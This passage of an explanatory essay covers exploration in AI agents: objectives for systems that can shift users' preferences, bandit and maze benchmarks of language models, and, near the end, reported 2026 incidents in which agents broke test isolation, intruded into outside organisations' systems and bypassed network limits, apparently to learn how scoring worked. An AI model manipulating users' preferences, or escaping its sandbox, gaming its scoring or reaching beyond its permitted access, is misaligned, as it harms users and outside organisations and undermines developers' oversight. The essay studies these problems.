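Both selves value never trying at 0.5, so the agent should try the new action if the weight w exceeds 2/7, or about 0.29. If w is 0, the agent refuses to try it, as the realistic agent does.

One objection is that an agent can raise the average by becoming easily pleased. In the example, the later self adds to the average only because it can no longer notice failure. Pettigrew could answer with an idea he takes from Derek Parfit, that we have more reason to care about future selves who are closely connected to us. Selves produced by drastic changes could then get little weight. This helps with sudden changes but less with gradual ones, where each self is close to the last.

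The weights are also meaningful only if both selves' values are on the same scale. If the later self scored the new action at 2 instead of 1 and nothing else changed, the threshold for w would fall from 0.29 to 0.12. One could set the scale using outcomes that both selves value equally, such as the known action in this example. For a person, good food or freedom from pain might work, though a large enough change could affect how much the person values those too.

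A different doubt about past selves is that it seems odd to let abandoned values limit a present choice. Pettigrew argues that we owe something to earlier selves whose sacrifices benefit us. Someone who saved for years for a project might have some reason to finish it after losing interest, although few people would want that reason to be strong.

### Eight objectives for changing preferences

Carroll and colleagues compare ways of settling the question for an AI system that can affect the preferences of the person it serves. Their model is an ordinary decision process in which the person's reward function can change along with the state of the world. They call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal under every reward function the person could come to have.

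In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can expose a man, Bob, to conspiracy theories. At first he would rate this at −100. The first exposure makes him a believer, and he rates each later one at 100, so exposing him gives the higher total over three or more rounds. This influence may seem obviously wrong, but Carroll and colleagues point out that it can look desirable in a different story with the same numbers, so the mathematics alone isn't enough to identify the right objective.

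We can apply their eight objectives to the new action that changes its own evaluator, again assuming that the agent keeps taking it after one trial. The table shows what each objective recommends at γ = 0.9 when the new action has a 0.3 or 0.6 probability of being good.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Good with probability 0.3 | Good with probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The evaluator in force in each round | Try (0.93) | Try |
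| Final reward | The last evaluator | Try (1) | Try |
| Initial reward | The first evaluator | Refuse (0.3) | Try |
| Natural shifts | The evaluators that would have arisen without the system | Refuse | Try |
| Constrained real-time | The evaluator in force, with no influence allowed | Refuse | Refuse |
| Myopic | The present evaluator, for the next round only | Refuse | Try |
| Privileged | One evaluator that the designer declares correct | Depends on the designer | Try |
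| ParetoUD | Every reachable evaluator must do at least as well as under inaction | Refuse | Try |

ParetoUD is one of two objectives that Carroll and colleagues propose. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, meaning that no reachable evaluator rates the policy below doing nothing. Among the policies that meet this condition, the system picks one that it can't improve for any evaluator without making it worse for another. In the second column of results, both evaluators prefer trying the new action, so ParetoUD allows the influence that the constrained objective forbids.

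The table makes some objectives look safer than they are. Using the initial evaluator can still give a system a reason to change the person, as Carroll and colleagues show with a case adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but once he becomes one he will hate it (−10 per round). A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

A short horizon doesn't reliably prevent influence either. It rules out slow forms of persuasion and leaves less time for influence to increase reward, but it also excludes long-term harm from the objective. A recommender that optimises one step ahead may choose clickbait because its objective includes the immediate click but not the later loss of trust. A long horizon can instead encourage influence. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple class of problems with one irreversible change, that a system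 maximising real-time reward will always cause the change if the average reward afterwards is higher and the horizon is long enough.

ParetoUD has the opposite fault. When evaluators disagree sharply, as in Bob's case, only doing nothing passes the test. It also gives every reachable evaluator a veto, even one that nobody would consider sane. Carroll and colleagues accept that the objective is conservative, but reply that if no action is unambiguously good, the designers may need to ask whether to build the system at all. That reply is less convincing for a tutor or therapist, whose purpose is to change people.

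The comparison uses only tiny examples with invented numbers and fully known preferences. Carroll and colleagues argue that a single example is enough to show that an objective can fail, and that real systems face a harder version of the problem because they must learn people's preferences. The examples don't show how often each objective would fail in practice. The model also leaves out explicit preferences about change, such as wanting to become less anxious but not by being deceived. Adding these might settle some cases, though a system could influence those preferences too.

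Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single definition of the best policy will work when preferences change, but they don't think this makes help impossible. People help friends and children whose values are changing, usually without a theory of whose evaluation counts, and often in ways that everyone involved finds acceptable.

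## How trained AI systems explore in practice

Wang and colleagues' network learned to explore because it was trained on thousands of bandit problems. A general-purpose language model learns mostly from text and from tasks with other aims, so researchers have to test whether it explores well. In the usual test, they describe a problem in the prompt, ask for an action, add the result to the prompt and ask again. The model's weights don't change, so it can learn only from the history in the prompt.

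### The first bandit tests

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models explore in-context?*, ran such tests on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are now several generations old. In the main problem, the model chose among five buttons. One gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, and the others each with probability 0.4. The researchers used up to 32 versions of the prompt, and most runs lasted 100 rounds.

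With the simplest prompt, in more than 60 per cent of 20 longer runs, GPT-4 stopped choosing the best button after some early rounds and never chose it again. These runs lasted 500 rounds and each wrong choice loses 0.2 on average, so abandoning the best button at the start lowers expected reward by about 100. The greedy rule also fails by abandoning the best button. In other tests, the models chose all the buttons about equally often and never settled on one.

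The only combination that worked well gave GPT-4 a hint to explore, an instruction to reason step by step, and a summary of how often it had pressed each button and that button's average reward. Across 40 runs of 200 rounds each, GPT-4 collected about as much reward as Thompson sampling. The same prompt failed when it contained the raw list of results instead of the summary. Krishnamurthy and colleagues warn that a useful summary may be hard to provide in larger problems, where an agent tries each option only a few times.

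### Greedy choices despite correct reasoning

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Greedy Agents*, looked for the causes of such failures in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. Each model played 64 bandits for 50 rounds. With ten actions to choose from and step-by-step reasoning, the smallest model tried four actions on average and the two larger ones tried 6.5. Without the reasoning, all three tried only about 2.5.

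With twenty actions, the larger models left 55 per cent untried. This is weak evidence of a mistake, because 50 rounds are too few to learn much about twenty actions. Over those 50 rounds, the larger models had lower regret than UCB, which starts by trying every action. The ten-action result is stronger evidence of a mistake, because the models' regret stayed well above UCB's.

The smallest model also tended to repeat an action that appeared many times in its history, regardless of the reward that action had produced. Across these tests, it picked the most frequent action 96 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for the largest model.

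The researchers then asked the largest model to write out the UCB rule, calculate each action's score and act on the result. It identified the right action in 87 per cent of cases, but in 64 per cent of those cases it instead chose the best action among those it had already tried. (The paper also reports 58 per cent, apparently as a share of all decisions.)

Schmied and colleagues next trained the two smaller models on bandits, reinforcing the reasoning and actions that led to reward. Regret fell for both. The smallest model's coverage of the ten actions dropped at first, then rose, and was about 12 percentage points higher after 30,000 updates. An extra reward of 1 for trying an action for the first time raised coverage from 50 to 70 per cent and lowered regret further. Training the model to imitate UCB brought its regret close to UCB's.

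Making the models try every action once at the start also greatly improved their results. Much of their loss therefore came from not collecting information they could have used.

### Separating the two kinds of failure

A low total reward doesn't show whether an agent failed to find a good option or found one and failed to use it. Grams, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation*, separate the two by asking what a perfect planner could earn from the information the agent has collected so far:

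- exploration gap = best possible return − the planner's return
- exploitation gap = the planner's return − the agent's return

The agent's regret is the sum of the two gaps. Suppose the new action in the two-action example is good. An agent that never tries it loses 0.5 per round, all through the exploration gap. An agent that tries it, gets 1 and then goes back to the known action also loses 0.5 per round, but through the exploitation gap.

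Regret can rise while an agent is making progress. In an example from Grams and colleagues, an agent gives up reward to look at a new part of its environment. Its regret rises from 6 to 12, but its exploration gap falls from 6 to 3.

In one study, researchers told language models to explore mazes and grids of rooms containing balls of different values. Most models explored poorly and covered a smaller share of the larger environments. Models with stronger reasoning did better. The study's method requires someone to calculate the perfect plan, which is feasible in a small maze but not in most real tasks.

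Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested language models on exploration and exploitation separately. At exploitation, the models did worse than a simple linear regression, even when the true relationship wasn't linear. They were more useful for exploring large sets of actions with meaningful descriptions, because they could suggest good candidates to try.

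### Finding the right option in the first place

Tests published in 2026 include stronger models, and several trace failures to poor exploration. *Failing to Explore* (2026) reports that simple explore-then-exploit programs beat language models on every task and at every budget tested. In a search for the highest point of a hidden landscape, the small model Qwen2.5-7B often settled near a local peak and used most of its remaining budget there.

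In April 2026, Park, Kim and colleagues tested 13 models on grid maps (*Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*). The agent saw only its surroundings and had to find a set of locations and activate them in the right order. The locations had random names, so general knowledge didn't help.

Park and colleagues could see only the agents' moves, so they counted a move as an error only if no reasonable strategy would produce it. A move is an error if it brings the agent no closer to any useful cell, or if it keeps retracing explored ground. It is an exploration error if the agent needed to find something new, and an exploitation error if the agent already knew where to go. If either exploring or exploiting would have been useful, the error counts as both.

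Differences in exploration error, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for about 95 per cent of the variation in success between models, while exploitation error accounted for less than 1 per cent. This is partly because the task doesn't let an agent activate a location it hasn't found. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on every map, so these maps can no longer show whether the strongest models explore badly.

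More exploration doesn't improve results in every task. In *EconEvals* (2025), a set of tests on economic decisions, the correlation between how much a model explored and how well it scored was modest and not statistically significant in four of six comparisons.

In *Look Before You Leap* (May 2026), Ye, Shi and colleagues studied agents that act on assumptions from training before checking whether those assumptions hold in a new environment. They gave each model 100 steps to explore simulated households, science laboratories and a crafting game, with no task to complete, and counted how many of a list of important places, objects and possible actions it found. They also gave each explorer's notes to a second model, always Qwen3-4B, which attempted tasks in the same environment.

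| Explorer | Share of checkpoints found | Change in the other model's success, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training on tasks | 12.6% | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B after training on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

Training the two small models to complete tasks made them explore less. Qwen3-4B explored slightly less in the households and much less in the other two environments. The other model did slightly worse with notes from shallow exploration, probably because the notes were incomplete or misleading.

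Ye and colleagues then added exploration attempts to training, one for every five attempts at a task, and rewarded the agent for the share of checkpoints it found. Qwen3-4B's average success rate rose from 73.9 to 77.2 per cent, and to 79.5 per cent when it could explore before receiving the task. The version trained only on tasks gained nothing from exploring first. In failed attempts, the task-only agent repeated actions 63 per cent of the time and never recovered from an error, while the agent with exploration training repeated actions 25 per cent of the time and recovered from about a fifth of its errors.

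Later tests found similar failures in other settings. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (July 2026), agents spent 50 rounds choosing which of two other agents to give work to. Over 30 runs, they usually committed to one within the first few rounds, often the worse one. UCB reliably found the better one.

*You Know What I Mean* (August 2026) is a benchmark that asks agents to find the item someone in a conversation is referring to. Among the stronger models, 70 to 92 per cent of failures happened before the agent had found the right item. Once agents had found it, they chose it 87 to 91 per cent of the time. Gemini 3 Flash did best by searching widely, while Claude Opus 4.7 used far fewer searches and was slightly less accurate. Whether that difference in accuracy matters depends on how much time and compute each search takes, which the accuracy figures don't include.

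### New candidates or repeated measurements

In Park and colleagues' maps, one visit to a cell shows everything there is to learn about it. Laboratory measurements are noisy, so an agent running experiments must also decide when to repeat one. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026), an October preprint from the company Xstendyl, tests how five models make this decision. The models include the recent GPT-6.1 Sol and older systems such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1.

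The agent had 60 measurements to find a good candidate among 160,000. Each measurement had a random error of about 7 per cent. At the end, the agent named one candidate and was scored on that candidate's true value. One set of values was artificial, and another came from real measurements of a protein called GB1, with the names scrambled so that a model couldn't answer from memory.

The table compares the models with a simple program that tries small changes to its best candidate and re-tests that candidate a fixed number of times per round. The best possible score is 8.76 in both cases.

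| Agent | Measurements spent on re-tests, artificial values | Score | Measurements spent on re-tests, GB1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Simple program | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

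The simple program narrowly beat every model on the artificial values, but Karim and Keon chose its number of re-tests after seeing which setting worked best, an advantage the models didn't have. The gaps were much larger on GB1, where Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 tried an average of only 3.9 and 2.4 different candidates. GPT-6.1 Sol scored slightly above the simple program there, though the difference may be due to chance.

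The right number of re-tests depends on how close the best candidates are. Among the artificial values, the top ten differ by at most about a third of the measurement error's standard deviation, so one reading of each can easily put them in the wrong order. On GB1, the top ten are spread over about three standard deviations, so a re-test usually wastes a measurement.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite problem on the artificial values. In 78 per cent of runs, it chose a candidate it had measured only once, which exposed it to the optimizer's curse. Karim and Keon replayed its runs, using the last round to re-test its top three candidates. This recovered only about 23 per cent of what it had lost by choosing the wrong candidate, because dozens of others still had only one reading each.

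A small policy trained by reinforcement learning on other artificial landscapes chose better candidates than all five language models. The language models had no tools and no memory beyond the history in the prompt, so a fuller system built on the same models might do better.

### What might cause these failures

One possible cause is training that rewards immediate success. In the two-action example without discounting, trying the new action is worthwhile only if at least two rounds follow. An agent trained only on two-round episodes would therefore learn to avoid the new action, and might still avoid it in a thousand-round task.

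Ye and colleagues provide the best evidence for this explanation, because they compared the same models before and after training on tasks. But Schmied and colleagues' models explored more after training on reward. A likely reason for the difference is that exploring a bandit increases reward within the same episode, while an agent can often complete a familiar kind of household task by following a routine. Researchers could test this by training copies of one model on the same tasks, with and without changes that make exploration necessary.

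Models may also make poor use of long histories. The only prompt that succeeded in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' study needed a summary. Park and colleagues tested newer models and found that adding a summary of each agent's own observations raised GPT-4.1's success from 63.0 to 92.6 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's from 51.9 to 88.9 per cent. The agent could have worked out everything in the summary from its history.

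Karim and Keon's results seem to contradict this. When they gave the three models that re-tested most a table of the models' own readings, the share of re-tests changed by at most five percentage points. A list of ten untried candidates cut re-testing sharply, and on GB1 it raised the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 by more than three points.

Park and colleagues' summary listed cells that the agent could reach but hadn't visited, whereas Karim and Keon's table covered only candidates that the agent had already measured. Perhaps the models needed a reminder of what they hadn't tried more than a record of what they had. Giving agents the two halves of Park and colleagues' summary separately would help settle this. However, a simple statistical model had ranked the list of candidates, so that list was more than a reminder.

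A third explanation is that good prior knowledge often makes exploration unnecessary. A model that knows where people keep plates doesn't need to open every cupboard. Park and colleagues tested this effect by replacing the random names with the steps of a pasta recipe. GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 15 to 45 per cent, and it made fewer exploration errors. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's success rate stayed at 25 per cent, but it made more exploration errors and fewer exploitation errors.

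Prior knowledge doesn't justify the failures in bandits or with scrambled names, because there is nothing useful to know in advance. A model might still have learned a habit of relying on prior knowledge. Researchers could test this by running the same task with familiar, random and misleading names. A model that explores little because it has good information should explore more once the names stop being informative, while one acting from habit would not. Ye and colleagues came close to this test when they moved objects and changed the rules in their simulated households. The model trained only on tasks then succeeded far less often, while the one with exploration training had a smaller drop.

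None of these explanations fully accounts for why the largest Gemma 2 model calculated the right action and then took another. Karim and Keon saw something similar in a much stronger system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which sometimes produced more than 16,000 tokens of reasoning before a single round of measurements and still usually chose a candidate with only one reading.

### Exploration during training

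Developers usually train agents in isolated environments that they can reset after each attempt. A bad action then spoils only that attempt, so developers can let the agent try almost anything. But training can reinforce only the actions the policy tries, as in Turner's example of the button.

In 2026 the isolation failed several times. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (OpenAI, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour and judged that they acted mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026). If so, they were exploring in the sense used here, but outside the environment where their designers expected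 it.

Anthropic disclosed in the same month that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026). In September, an agent at OpenAI got past its network restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the training run.

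Resetting an environment doesn't undo what an agent has done to systems outside it, so even rare failures of isolation matter when agents make many attempts. If each attempt had an independent one-in-a-million chance of breaking the isolation, a training run of a million attempts would have about a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure. The chance per attempt could also grow during training, because if getting out helped an agent score well, training would reinforce whatever it had done to get out.

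Both developers responded by stopping some of the exploration. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. After the September incident, OpenAI paused all other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools, and said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.
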